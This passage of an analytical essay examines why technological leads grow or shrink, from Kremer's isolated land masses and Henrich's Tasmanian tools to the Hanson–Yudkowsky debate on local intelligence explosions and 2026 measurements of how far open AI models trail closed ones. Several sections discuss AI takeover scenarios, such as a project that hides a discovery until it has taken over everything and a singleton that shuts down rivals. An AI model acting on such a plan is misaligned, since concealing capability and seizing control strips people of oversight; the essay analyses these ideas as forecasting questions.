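| Sub-Saharan Africa, 1950–2016 | 9% | 71% | 7% |

The equation fits Western Europe and Japan well. It even roughly predicts their later stall, since both were still at 71–73% of the American level in 2016. But the close fit is limited evidence for the equation, because rebuilding after the war would have produced some of the same fast growth, and Europeans also chose to work fewer hours.

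The prediction is nearly three times too high for China and ten times too high for sub-Saharan Africa. Slower copying can explain the Chinese figure. If China closed about 1% of the gap each year instead of 5%, it would have reached about 25% of the American level by 2016. Africa is harder to explain this way, because in this equation a country far behind the frontier should grow quickly even if it copies slowly. Matching the African figure would require a copying rate of about 0.15% a year, at which a new technique would take nearly seven centuries to arrive on average. Mobile phones and vaccines arrived far sooner than that, so something other than the arrival of ideas must be holding incomes down.

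Yudkowsky's answer therefore works best for the countries he was asking about, the leader and its closest rivals. The rivals had schools, engineers, capital and governments that could put foreign knowledge to use, and even they stayed 15 to 25 years of growth behind. Countries that lacked these things, or that a more powerful country held back, fell further behind over two centuries.

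## Societies that exchanged little knowledge

If the spread of knowledge keeps leads small, societies without contact should have reached very different levels of development. In an online forum, one reader replied to Yudkowsky's puzzle that this had already happened. Before Columbus, the Americas were far behind Europe, and so was sub-Saharan Africa, which had little exchange with it. The reader's third example, China, fits less well. It developed fairly separately from Europe until recently, yet it was ahead in some periods and behind in others, which should not happen so easily if being ahead helps a society extend its lead.

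These regions differed in many ways besides how much contact they had. A better test would use societies that began alike and then lost all contact with each other. Rising seas created a few of these at the end of the last ice age.

### Five land masses

Kremer used societies that exchanged little knowledge to test his model of population and technology. Around 10,000 BC, the ice caps melted and the sea flooded several land bridges, which almost ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. Flinders Island, a small island off Tasmania, lost its land bridge somewhat later. Kremer assumed that every region started with similar technology and the same number of people per square kilometre, so larger regions would have had more people and more potential inventors.

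By 1500, larger regions had more advanced technology. The Old World was the most advanced. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians hunted and gathered. Tasmanians also hunted and gathered, but without boomerangs, spear-throwers, bone tools or stone tools with handles. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

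The first three columns of figures are Kremer's estimates for about 1500. The fourth is the density his model predicts when fitted to the Old World. The last repeats his calculation with φ at 0 instead of 1, assuming that land accounts for a third of output.

| | Area (million km²) | People (million) | People per km² | Prediction, φ = 1 | Prediction, φ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | (fitted) | (fitted) |
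| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 | 0.074 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.035 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Flinders | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

(Kremer's text gives Flinders 680 km² and his table ten times as much, but it comes last either way.)

If technology were unrelated to size, the chance of the four inhabited regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 24. Including Flinders lowers it to 1 in 120. The evidence is weaker than these odds suggest, because they don't show which aspect of size mattered. There are only five cases, and Tasmania may have been more densely populated than mainland Australia. Kremer explains this by noting that more than half of Australia is desert, which is reasonable but shows how much the comparison depends on land quality.

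Jared Diamond's book *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) gives the best-known rival explanation. Eurasia had far more wild plants and animals that people could domesticate. Of the 14 large mammals domesticated before modern times, 13 came from Eurasia, one from South America and none from Australia. Eurasia also runs mainly from east to west, so a crop could spread a long way without reaching a very different climate, whereas a crop moving through the Americas had to cross the tropics. A larger land mass tends to have both more people and more useful species, so the effects of the two can't be separated with only five cases.

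Diamond's argument about climate is partly about diffusion, since it explains why farming spread more easily within some land masses than others. It does little to explain the smallest islands, and Diamond himself attributed Tasmania's simple technology to its small population. In his Discover article *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, he describes flying over the strait, only 14 miles wide, between Tasmania and the small islands south of Flinders.

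Kremer adds two less isolated societies, Britain and Japan. Britain fell behind the rest of Europe after the sea cut it off around 5500 BC, and migrants brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC. The Japanese case is doubtful, because Kremer describes Japan's early inhabitants as very primitive, but people there made some of the oldest known pottery in the world.

### A growing lead without a high φ

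By 1500 the Old World had about 13 times as many people per square kilometre as the Americas. In Kremer's model, better technology feeds more people on the same land, and if land accounts for a third of output, population density rises with the cube of technology. On that assumption, the Old World's technology was about 2.4 times as productive. That ratio is much smaller than today's income gap between rich and poor countries, though it is a poor guide to what ships, steel and gunpowder could do in a war.

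Judging by Kremer's population figures, the Old World had reached the population density that the Americas had in 1500 by about 2000 BC, so the Americas lagged by roughly 3,500 years. This long lag gave the Old World only a modest lead in productivity because growth was so slow, averaging about 0.025% a year.

The divergence also does not show that φ was above 1, because population grew along with technology. If population rises with the cube of *A* and λ is 1, the exponent on *A* in the idea production function rises from φ to φ + 3. A lead between isolated regions of equal size then grows whenever φ is above −2.

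A lower φ fits the Americas slightly better. Kremer's prediction is too low by a factor of more than six with φ at 1, and by a factor of about five with φ at 0. With φ at −1 it would be about 0.12, a third of the actual figure. Kremer can get about 0.2 with φ at 1 by treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region and assuming a larger population in 10,000 BC. The land masses are fairly good evidence that isolation lets gaps grow. But because the assumptions can be adjusted so much, they are poor evidence for the kind of increasing returns in Yudkowsky's puzzle.

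### Lost tools in Tasmania

The people of Tasmania seem to have lost technology that their ancestors had. According to *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004), the sea separated them from the mainland between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and their toolkit had only about 24 items when Europeans arrived. Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north used almost all of these and hundreds more, including nets, sewn bark canoes and spears with several prongs.

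The earliest bone tools in Tasmania are at least 18,000 years old. At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. They found no bone tools from after about 3,500 years ago. Tasmanians probably lost warm clothing too, since they had used some of the bone tools to make it.

Fish bones also disappear from the record about 3,800 years ago. This evidence is weaker, because the fish may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich points out that seal bones keep appearing after the fish bones stop, and that Tasmanians would have lacked many other tools even if they had never fished.

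His explanation is that difficult skills need a large pool of learners. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person among *N* learners. A typical copy is worse than the original by an amount α, but copies vary, with a spread of β, and occasionally one is better. The average skill changes at each step by:

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

When more people learn a skill, the best of them is likely to be better at it, which gives the next generation a better person to learn from. The skill improves if the number of learners, *N*, is above e^(α/β − 0.577) and decays if *N* is below it.

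Suppose α is 7 times β for an easy skill and 8 times β for a harder one. To keep improving, the easy skill needs about 620 learners and the harder one about 1,670. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians, leaves out children and most of the old, assumes that men and women learned different crafts, and arrives at about 800 learners. With that many, Tasmanians would keep improving the easy skill while losing the harder one. This resembles the archaeological record, in which their stone tools became slightly finer as bone tools disappeared. But the population figure is very uncertain, as colonial writers' estimates ranged from 2,000 to 20,000. With 20,000 people, the harder skill would have survived.

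Henrich assumes that people everywhere are equally able, so his model varies only how many people can learn from each other. The model also includes forgetting, which the idea production function leaves out. An isolated group can therefore come to know less than other groups even if those groups learn nothing new.

Some archaeologists think that Tasmanians gave up these tools for good reasons. Greasing the skin, for example, may have worked better than clothes in a wet climate. Henrich's best reply is a comparison with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, where the climate is similar but harsher and people also hunted seals and birds. They had bows, nets, sewn clothing, good canoes and several kinds of barbed spear. There were at least twice as many of them as Tasmanians, and they stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. A cold, wet climate also can't easily explain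 the simple tools of the Tiwi, about 5,500 people who lived on two tropical islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland. In a comparison of 23 foraging groups, the Tiwi tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest tools for getting food.

### Did people really learn from the best?

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that the model is wrong about how people learn. Studies of small societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents rather than from the most skilled person around. In simulations, population size makes no difference to skill if people copy only their parents or follow the majority, and it matters only within a certain range if they copy at random.

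Henrich had partly anticipated this objection. If people usually copy their parents but sometimes copy the most skilled person, change is slower, but the number of learners needed to preserve a skill stays the same. His result therefore requires only that people sometimes learn from the most skilled. Vaesen and colleagues reply, in effect, that even this is an assumption, because people in different societies learn from relatives, friends or the majority, and nobody knows which was usual in ancient Tasmania.

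They also point out that people can practise more when a skill starts to decline. A group whose catch falls from 100 fish a day to 90 does not have to abandon its nets, especially if it has fewer people to feed. This seems right, and it makes the model's shift from complex tools to simple ones less automatic than it looks.

Archaeologists also dispute the evidence. Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016) summarises the critics' view that the Tasmanian record conflicts with the model's predictions. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (Read, 2012) reached a similar conclusion about Tasmania and the Pacific islands. Even if Henrich's account is correct, it would be hard to show from one island with a patchy record.

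### Fishing tools in the Pacific

In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the marine tools of ten island societies around the time of early European contact. Islands with smaller populations had fewer types of tool and simpler ones. Malekula, the least populous, had about 1,100 people and 13 types of tool, while Hawaii had about 275,000 people and 71 types.

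Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only about 5.5 times as many types of tool. If every doubling of population had the same proportional effect, each would add about 24% more types. This looks like a weak scale effect, with strongly diminishing returns to extra people. But tool counts don't measure productivity directly, and an estimate based on only the two extreme cases is very rough.

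The effect of contact is less clear. Manus had about 13,000 people, little contact with other islands and 28 types of tool. Chuuk had fewer people and more contact, and had 40 types. But the Trobriand Islands, which also had a lot of contact and a population close to Chuuk's, had only 19. Hawaii had little contact and the most types of all.

Tests elsewhere have given mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that among 40 farming and herding groups, the larger groups had more kinds of tools and more complex tools. Hunter-gatherers mostly do not fit this pattern. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) quotes a review in which more than two-thirds of the tests failed to support the population hypothesis. For hunter-gatherers, the risk that food would run out predicted toolkits better than population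 density did.

We should expect some of these failures if knowledge spreads. Kline and Boyd point out that two earlier negative tests used groups on continents and had no data on how much contact the groups had. A small group with many neighbours can borrow their tools, so its own population predicts its technology poorly, as is true of Belgium today. According to Kremer, even very slow diffusion is enough to break the link between a country's population and its growth.

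If only isolated groups can test the hypothesis, as this defence implies, then most of the evidence comes from a few islands. Henrich's exact threshold probably doesn't deserve much weight, but it seems safer to conclude that small isolated groups had less technology than large connected ones.

Contact may let groups combine their knowledge as well as copy it. In the model in *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (2017), separate populations develop their own techniques, and migrants then combine them into inventions that neither population would have made alone. A leader that cut off contact would lose these combinations too, even if the other group knew less overall.

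### Hominids and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's more extreme example is the growing lead of hominids, the line of apes that led to humans, over chimpanzees. Useful mutations spread among hominids, but as far as anyone knows, almost none crossed into the chimpanzee gene pool. He argues that if these mutations had crossed, hominids would not have pulled far ahead, however strongly each improvement helped to produce the next.

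The hominid case is a good example of a lead that grew because none of the leader's gains spread to the other line. The two lines began as a single species, so neither started ahead, and the gap is now far larger than any between human societies. But the improvement was in the brain itself, so the case can't test whether returns to knowledge increase when brains stay the same.

The widening gap in intelligence between hominids and chimpanzees is not clear evidence that returns to better brains increased. Competition among hominids probably came to depend more on intelligence than it did among chimpanzees, so natural selection would have favored better brains more strongly. That stronger selection could have widened the gap even if returns stayed constant. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says that we cannot strongly conclude that brains became easier to improve as they got better.

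He does think the gap rules out sharply diminishing returns. A mutation that raises its carrier's expected number of offspring by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading to the whole population. In a population of 500,000, the spread takes around 875 generations. If each improvement to the brain had brought a much smaller benefit than the one before, the brain's evolution would soon have almost stopped. The argument is plausible, but it concerns reproductive success rather than ability. He notes that if hominids competed for mates by seeming clever, a tiny gain in intelligence could have brought a large gain in offspring.

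Chimpanzees were also adapting to their own way of life rather than following the path that hominids took, and they may never have developed language however long they had. Their lag behind hominids therefore can't be measured in years, whereas Germany was 43 years behind Britain in 1913.

Besides the genetic barrier, chimpanzees lacked what economists would call absorptive capacity, because they could not use most of what hominids knew. In Yudkowsky's 2008 dialogue *Surprised by Brains*, one speaker claims that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than anything it could offer in return would justify. A sceptic objects that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with hominids and should therefore be nearly as good at trading ideas, but the first speaker turned out to be right. Apes do learn from each other to some extent. Henrich cites a study in which groups of apes had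 more local customs if their members spent more time with animals outside their close family. But this learning has not led to anything like human technology.

Better brains did not immediately bring fast technological progress. Hominids made stone handaxes for a very long time with little change, and the pace picked up only after handaxes disappeared, between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago. *The acheulean handaxe* (2016) discusses the idea that an improvement in the brain caused this faster pace. An improvement about 100,000 years ago could explain why signs of modern behaviour appeared in Africa soon afterwards, but not why they disappeared between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago and returned later. Some of the human lead must therefore have depended on conditions that let people keep and build on what they knew.

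When a commenter called the analogy superficial, Yudkowsky agreed and added, "If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended." Hanson drew a different lesson from the same history. He wrote that species boundaries had stopped brain improvements from reaching chimpanzees, but that among humans, innovations also spread by imitation and communication, which had limited the gains of whoever had them first. He wanted to know what barrier would stop future innovations from spreading in the same way.

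## Whether AI projects would share their improvements

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that AI projects would struggle to share improvements because their programs differed so much in design that one could hardly use what another had learned. The gains from self-improvement would therefore stay where they started. Hanson thought these differences were temporary, a result of the field being young.

### Incompatible designs

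In a post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky considered whether AIs might trade what they had learned or improvements to their code, and saw little trade in either. Someone writing a chess program could download a database of old games, but nobody sold a ready-made understanding of chess. Even two copies of the same program would have trouble sharing what they had learned if each formed its own concept of an apple and built further ideas on it, because their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language".

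Improvements to code had the same problem, because a change that helps one program may make no sense in another. General insights would be easier to transfer, but a buyer would have to understand AI theory well enough to adapt them. Yudkowsky thought that by the time many AIs could do that, the intelligence explosion would already have started. He also expected cheaper computing to reduce trade, because it makes relearning everything from raw data easier.

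Hanson replied that almost every technology starts out in a wide variety of styles and then converges on one that later seems obvious. Early car makers tried steam, for example. Researchers with grand visions have little reason to make their systems compatible, but companies that sell software try much harder to do so. He thought that people who start from scratch rarely beat groups whose shared standards let them build on each other's work.

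Hanson also thought that an AI would need a huge amount of content. His favourite example was Cyc, a project started in 1984 by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, whose staff entered facts about the everyday world by hand. Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby isn't just the right architecture fed with raw data. Hanson said that babies also inherit a lot of information about which patterns to look for, and that adults direct their attention and tell them things.

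Hanson listed conditions that let the best competitor win by a wide margin, such as design that depends on a few crucial choices, or rivals who learn little about each other's work. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added other conditions, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

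### What secrecy costs

In 2014, after reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Hanson asked how one small project could innovate faster than the rest of the world put together. He argued that "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which uses many pieces of software, so there is no single place to improve it. He imagined someone in the year 1000 who heard that industry was coming and that it involved iron and coal, and who pictured a blacksmith forging an industry. In nine years as an AI researcher, Hanson had never seen one overall design do hugely better than other reasonable designs. He made similar arguments in *The Age of Em* in 2016, and in 2023 he was still sceptical of a sudden local explosion.

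On this view, a project that hides its improvements stops others from building on them but loses the money it could have made by selling them.

Suppose progress consists of 1,000 improvements, each of which raises performance by 0.5%, and one project finds 100 of them. If it keeps these to itself but learns the other 900, it ends up about 65% ahead of rivals who have only the 900. If it has only its own 100, it is behind those rivals by a factor of 54. So a project gains most from hiding its discoveries when everyone else publishes. If ten such projects each hid their own 100, none would be ahead of the others.

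One very large discovery would change this. If a single insight multiplies performance by 100, whoever has it leads by that factor until somebody else finds it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of both men's predictions, quotes Yudkowsky's guess that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from human level, with perhaps only one or two that were important. Hanson expected something like a power law, with many small insights and a few large ones. This leaves room for Yudkowsky's view, because in some power laws the few largest items make up most of the total.

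### The five-second example

Yudkowsky thinks that if the returns to a discovery are large enough, one project wins whatever the other conditions are. This is his strongest argument for a local explosion, and it does not depend on projects having incompatible designs.

His example is a simple trick that gives its finder superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology (the ability to build things almost atom by atom) five seconds later. The next project would be extremely unlikely to find the same trick within those five seconds. Even if a rival needed only a day on average, the chance would be about 1 in 17,000.

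The finder would also have no reason to sell. A buyer might offer a billion dollars in the first second, but Yudkowsky points out that the finder would gain far more by keeping quiet until it had taken over everything. The novelist in his other example has an incentive to sell.

He made the example so extreme that he didn't find it plausible himself. In a more realistic version, the outcome depends on how long it takes to exploit a discovery (*T*) and how long rivals take on average to find or steal it (*R*). If rivals have the same chance of getting it every day, the probability that the finder finishes first is e^(−T/R). If *T* is five seconds and *R* is one day, this is almost 1. If *T* is a year and *R* is six months, it is about 14%. The finder might as well sell the discovery in that case, since rivals will probably get it before the finder has gained much from it.

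AI companies can sell their work without giving all of it away. Customers pay for answers from a model that runs on the company's computers, but they never receive its weights, the numbers that the model acquired in training. The company therefore gets the revenue that Hanson thought it would lose by keeping secrets, while its rivals learn much less than they would from a published paper.

Other projects can still learn something from a model by training their own models on its answers. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* describes hobbyists doing this in 2023 to transfer skills from OpenAI's GPT-4 to versions of LLaMA, a smaller model from Meta.

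### The two extreme scenarios

In 2013 Yudkowsky listed the conditions for an extremely local intelligence explosion and for an extremely global one. The conditions fall roughly into pairs.

| | Extremely local | Extremely global |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | So different that an AI learns more easily from raw data than from another AI | Similar enough for AIs to trade content and code |
| Secrecy | Leading projects publish little | Selling an innovation pays much better than using it alone |
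| Number of projects | Few | Very many |
| Source of progress | One project's basic algorithmic advance | The whole AI economy and academic research |
| Effect of size | One AI can spread over far more hardware and stay unified | Large AIs have to split into parts with their own goals |
| Followers | The leader can shut them down or restrict them | They catch up cheaply, and leaders leave them alone |
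| Size of leads | A late surge turns seven days into a gulf | Nobody solves 90% of a problem before someone else has solved 88% |

The local scenario ends with a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a single power with no serious rivals. The global one ends with a lot of trade and nobody in overall control.

Yudkowsky warned that these conditions need not occur together. An industry could have one standard design and still consist of a few secretive companies. Very large returns could also produce a single winner even if every other row in the table were global.

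Even if no single AI project became dominant, a global intelligence explosion might leave humans out. People can't install a new algorithm in their brains, so he compared them to a country that keeps out foreign investment by law and can stay poor indefinitely.

He leaned towards the local scenario more because of the returns he expected from self-improvement than because of the variety of AI designs, and he respected Hanson's argument that this variety might disappear. Chess programs had already moved him towards Hanson's view. Once programmers released them as open source, they shared more algorithmic improvements and progress sped up. He wrote that this, together with Hanson's argument, had made the global scenario seem "not completely unthinkable". He was grudgingly conceding that the sharing he had doubted in 2008 was happening in at least one part of AI.

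He also thought that policy might decide the outcome if the conditions were finely balanced. A well-funded project with good intentions might build enough of a lead to become a singleton, even in a world that would otherwise have a global explosion.

### What AI developers have shared

Hanson was right that AI projects would share designs. In 2017 researchers at Google published the Transformer, a type of neural network, and nearly all leading language models since then have used some version of it. Developers also use it for images and speech, so an improvement to it can help projects across the field. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* remarks that AI work builds on other work so easily that many people worried about the risks would like researchers to work in secret.

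The AI industry has become more secretive, which brings it closer to the local scenario, in which an intelligence explosion stays in one project. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training methods, citing competition and safety. Google had published the Transformer, but the Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months.

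Secrecy has mostly slowed the spread of methods rather than stopped it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid the details of its training and most of its reasoning. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same kind, along with the model's weights and a paper explaining its training. Even when a company keeps its methods secret, it can't sell the product without revealing that they work, so rivals learn which line of research is worth funding.

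Yudkowsky did better on learned content. Two networks can learn the same thing and store it in different places. The unit that responds to apples might be number 12 in one and number 840 in the other, so averaging their weights position by position mixes unrelated quantities. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that averaging works between language models that share their starting weights and early training. This covers different versions of one company's model, or several people's modifications of the same open model, but not models that rival companies trained separately from the start.

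Developers can pass on what a model has learned in other ways. They can attach a trained image model to a trained language model by training a fairly small connection between them, or use distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's outputs. *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them* reports that standard distillation often fails when both models are already trained, because the student can lose some of what it knew. Having the student imitate the teacher on only part of the training data allowed knowledge to pass between nearly all the pairs tested, even from a weaker model to a stronger one. But these were mainly image-recognition models, which do a much narrower job than a modern language model.

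Exchanging internal states directly is harder still. In one attempt to pass information between language models, the translated states closely matched the receiving model's own (a cosine similarity of about 0.97, where 1 means they point in the same direction), but they helped the receiving model no more than sending it nothing.

A project's lead may not stay local even if AIs' weights can't be merged. In Yudkowsky's local scenario, each project downloads a large dataset and lets its AI relearn the lessons, instead of trading content with other AIs. Companies came to build language models in much this way, but they all downloaded much the same public text, so each could get most of the content without a rival's help.

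A follower can also replace its own model with a complete copy of the leader's, if the leader releases the weights or someone steals them. A country can't copy another country's engineers in this way. Merging is only needed when each model contains knowledge that the other lacks.

A commenter on the review suggested that people had put little effort into combining language models because the models had all been trained on similar text and had learned the same things. As companies train more on private data, such as records of how customers use their products, their models may differ more. The companies would then have more to gain from an exchange, but they would still have good reasons to refuse it.

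### Grading the predictions

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* grades predictions the two men made between 2008 and 2013 and compares how surprised each man's followers would have been by what had happened by 2023.

| Question | Better prediction, according to the review |
|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising approach? | Yudkowsky, who thought it had almost no chance |
| Would AI come before computer emulations of human brains? | Yudkowsky, by a little |
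| Could AI systems easily exchange learned content? | Hanson |
| Would improvements in one project help others? | Hanson |
| Would algorithms be much more important than computing power? | Hanson, who doubted it |
| Could the right architecture make human knowledge unimportant? | Unclear |
| Would simple architectures work well across many tasks? | Unclear, since neither made a definite prediction |

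The reviewer thought Hanson did a little better overall, but that readers could reasonably conclude anything from a tie to a clear win for him.

Several commenters disagreed, mostly about learned content. One was surprised that the point went to Hanson, because exchanging knowledge between two language models seemed "approximately impossible" except by training one on the other's outputs. Another would have given the point to Yudkowsky, because developers mostly train new systems from scratch, which would be surprising if Hanson were right.

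The reviewer and these critics were partly judging different claims. The reviewer counted people sharing models and methods, which they do all the time. Yudkowsky had mainly been writing about AIs directly trading what they had learned or changes to their own code. The reviewer admitted that no AI of 2023 was independent enough to do that. So the grade for sharing improvements seems right for human researchers, but it is weaker evidence of what AIs would do during an explosion.

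Some commenters also thought the review was too kind to Hanson. In 2008 he had written that creating human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture was "pure fantasy", but language models come close to fitting that description. He had also expected AIs to use Cyc's hand-written facts well before they could use ordinary human writing, and the reverse happened. However, language models are trained on a large part of everything people have written, so he was right that a general AI would need to inherit a great deal of human content, though wrong about how it would do so.

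Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program that became superhuman without studying human games, as evidence that centuries of accumulated human skill could be worth very little to the right architecture. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed narrow tools to progress quickly without drawing on such skill. The reviewer gives Yudkowsky some credit for Go, but notes that DeepMind's later program for StarCraft, a much messier game, started from human play.

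The computing used in large training runs doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020, and much of the progress in AI depended on it. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had guessed that a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's. If a team in a basement can't afford to train a leading model, an explosion is much less likely to start there unnoticed. But the same cost keeps the number of leading projects small, which is one of the conditions for the local scenario, and computing power can't spread by copying as ideas can.

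Another commenter compared predictions like these to astrology because people were still arguing, long after the events, about who had been right. The comparison is a little harsh, since hardly anyone defends Cyc now, but it is fair about the overall score, which depends on how one weighs a handful of loosely worded claims. Yudkowsky has said that he did better than Hanson.

The early record of openness is also an unreliable guide to what companies will do later. Researchers published the Transformer when keeping it secret was worth far less than it would be now. As discoveries become more valuable and quicker to exploit, the incentive for secrecy in the five-second example gets stronger, so projects may share least when sharing would most limit their leads.

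### One large project or several small ones

A comment on the debate raises a possibility that neither man's position quite covers. An AI's ability to innovate might increase faster than its size. A large AI could then keep growing faster than its smaller competitors even if it sold them every innovation it made.

Suppose a project of size *s* produces innovations at a rate proportional to s^k, sells each one to everybody, and spends the income on getting bigger. All projects then have the same technology but differ in size. Each project's growth rate is proportional to s^(k−1), so *k* affects its growth in the same way that φ affects an isolated economy's.

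If *k* is 1.2, a project twice as large as its rival produces 2.3 times as many innovations and grows 15% faster. If the rival doubles in a year, the leader grows by a factor of 2.15, so it goes from 2 times the rival's size to 2.15 times. The ratio stays at 2 if *k* is 1 and falls if *k* is lower.

The commenter then realised that the better comparison is between one large project and several small ones of the same total size. With *k* at 1.2, one project produces 58% more than ten projects a tenth of its size combined. The advantage may be larger, because the small projects will sometimes make the same discovery independently. They can avoid some of this duplication by selling their results quickly, but not when they are working on the same problem at the same time.

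Evidence from business firms gives little support for a *k* above 1. Economists have usually found that large firms produce fewer patents per dollar of research than small ones. Wesley Cohen and Steven Klepper argued in 1996 that large firms can profit from pursuing less promising ideas as well, because they can apply each improvement to more output. On their account, the lower patent rate does not mean that large firms are worse at research. Even so, size only makes each discovery more profitable and does not make researchers more inventive.

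Comparing brains suggests the opposite. In the posts collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky observed that a human brain is about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees together are less capable than one human. But he also thought that most of the difference came from better design rather than size, so we can't use the comparison to estimate *k*. Language models are a closer comparison. The smallest LLaMA model is much worse than the largest, and there is no obvious way to combine ten small models into one as good as a single large model. A company with ten times the computing power of its rivals can therefore train a model that none of them could.

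It is less clear that such a company can also organise its research as one system. In the global scenario, a large AI has to split up because its parts can't communicate fast enough, and those parts then pursue their own goals. The AI would then innovate much like a group of smaller AIs, and *k* would be close to 1. Yudkowsky doubted that the goals would diverge, and cited insect colonies and the human brain as examples of many parts working together without serious conflict.

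Even if *k* is above 1, this helps only projects that are already large. A project with 1% of the world's AI research, competing with 99 others of the same size, gets no advantage from it. The small, unnoticed team that Hanson found implausible would be at a disadvantage against any larger rival, and could make up for this only with a discovery that it kept to itself.

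## How large the leads between AI developers are

AI companies publish much less than they did when Google released the Transformer paper, yet their rivals have mostly stayed within a year of them. In early 2026, the best models that anyone can download were about four months behind the best closed ones. Since 2023, the best Chinese models have been about seven months behind the best American ones on average. The leading American companies are often only weeks apart.

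These lags are much shorter than the 43 years between Britain and Germany in 1913. But AI improves so quickly that a few months can make a noticeable difference, and companies don't release everything they have.

### From test scores to months

Most of these figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one scale. A single benchmark can't compare models over several years, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. Epoch links the benchmarks through models that took more than one. If models A and B took an old test, and B and C took a harder new one, B's two scores show roughly how much harder the new test is, which lets Epoch compare A with C.

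Each model ends up with a capability *C* and each benchmark with a difficulty *D*. Epoch AI links them to test scores with S-shaped logistic curves, which have roughly this form:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here *s* sets how steep the curve is. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test should score 50%. If *s* is 0.2, a model 5 points higher on the index should score 73%, and one 8 points higher should score 83%.

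Epoch fixed the scale arbitrarily by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The ratio of two scores therefore means very little. For example, a model at 165 is not 10% more capable than GPT-5 in any useful sense. Measuring the lag in months avoids this problem.

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI calculated that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lagged the best model in the world by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The average lag from January 2023 to October 2025 was three months. For each day in 2026 up to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model in the world had not been significantly better. To allow for errors in the scores, they resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the models' scores each time. An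 open-weight model counted as having caught up with an earlier leading model if it scored higher in at least 5% of these samples.

The lag rose to six months when Edwards and Emberson dropped the 5% rule and required the open model to have the higher score. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, had scored 153.5, so by score alone Kimi was at least five months behind.

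The best score on the index has risen by about 15 points a year, or 14 in a later estimate by Epoch AI for the period since September 2024. Edwards and Emberson measured an average gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At 15 points a year, that is more than six months of progress, while four months would be only 5 points. The longer lag fits the stricter test much better, so six months seems the better estimate of how far behind open models were.

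For countries, the lag was the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. Nobody can measure that until the follower gets there, so Epoch instead measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The two measures agree only if the lag stays constant.

Progress also comes in jumps as companies release new models, so the measured lead depends on which releases one compares. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to the Chinese and US models and measure the distance between them. Using a different index, from Artificial Analysis, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. By then, the best closed model scored 60, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2.

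### Estimates from 2026

In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which used AISI's own hacking tests to compare GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Zhipu, with older closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. When attacking a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

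AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. Also, a model that stalls halfway through one may have the hacking skill but be unable to sustain a long task.

The narrower gap may not last. GLM-5.2 matched models from before April 2026, when two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps AISI had measured. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, lagged by 6 to 7 months. It used a version of Epoch's index limited to cyber tests, so its result can't be compared with AISI's to show a trend.

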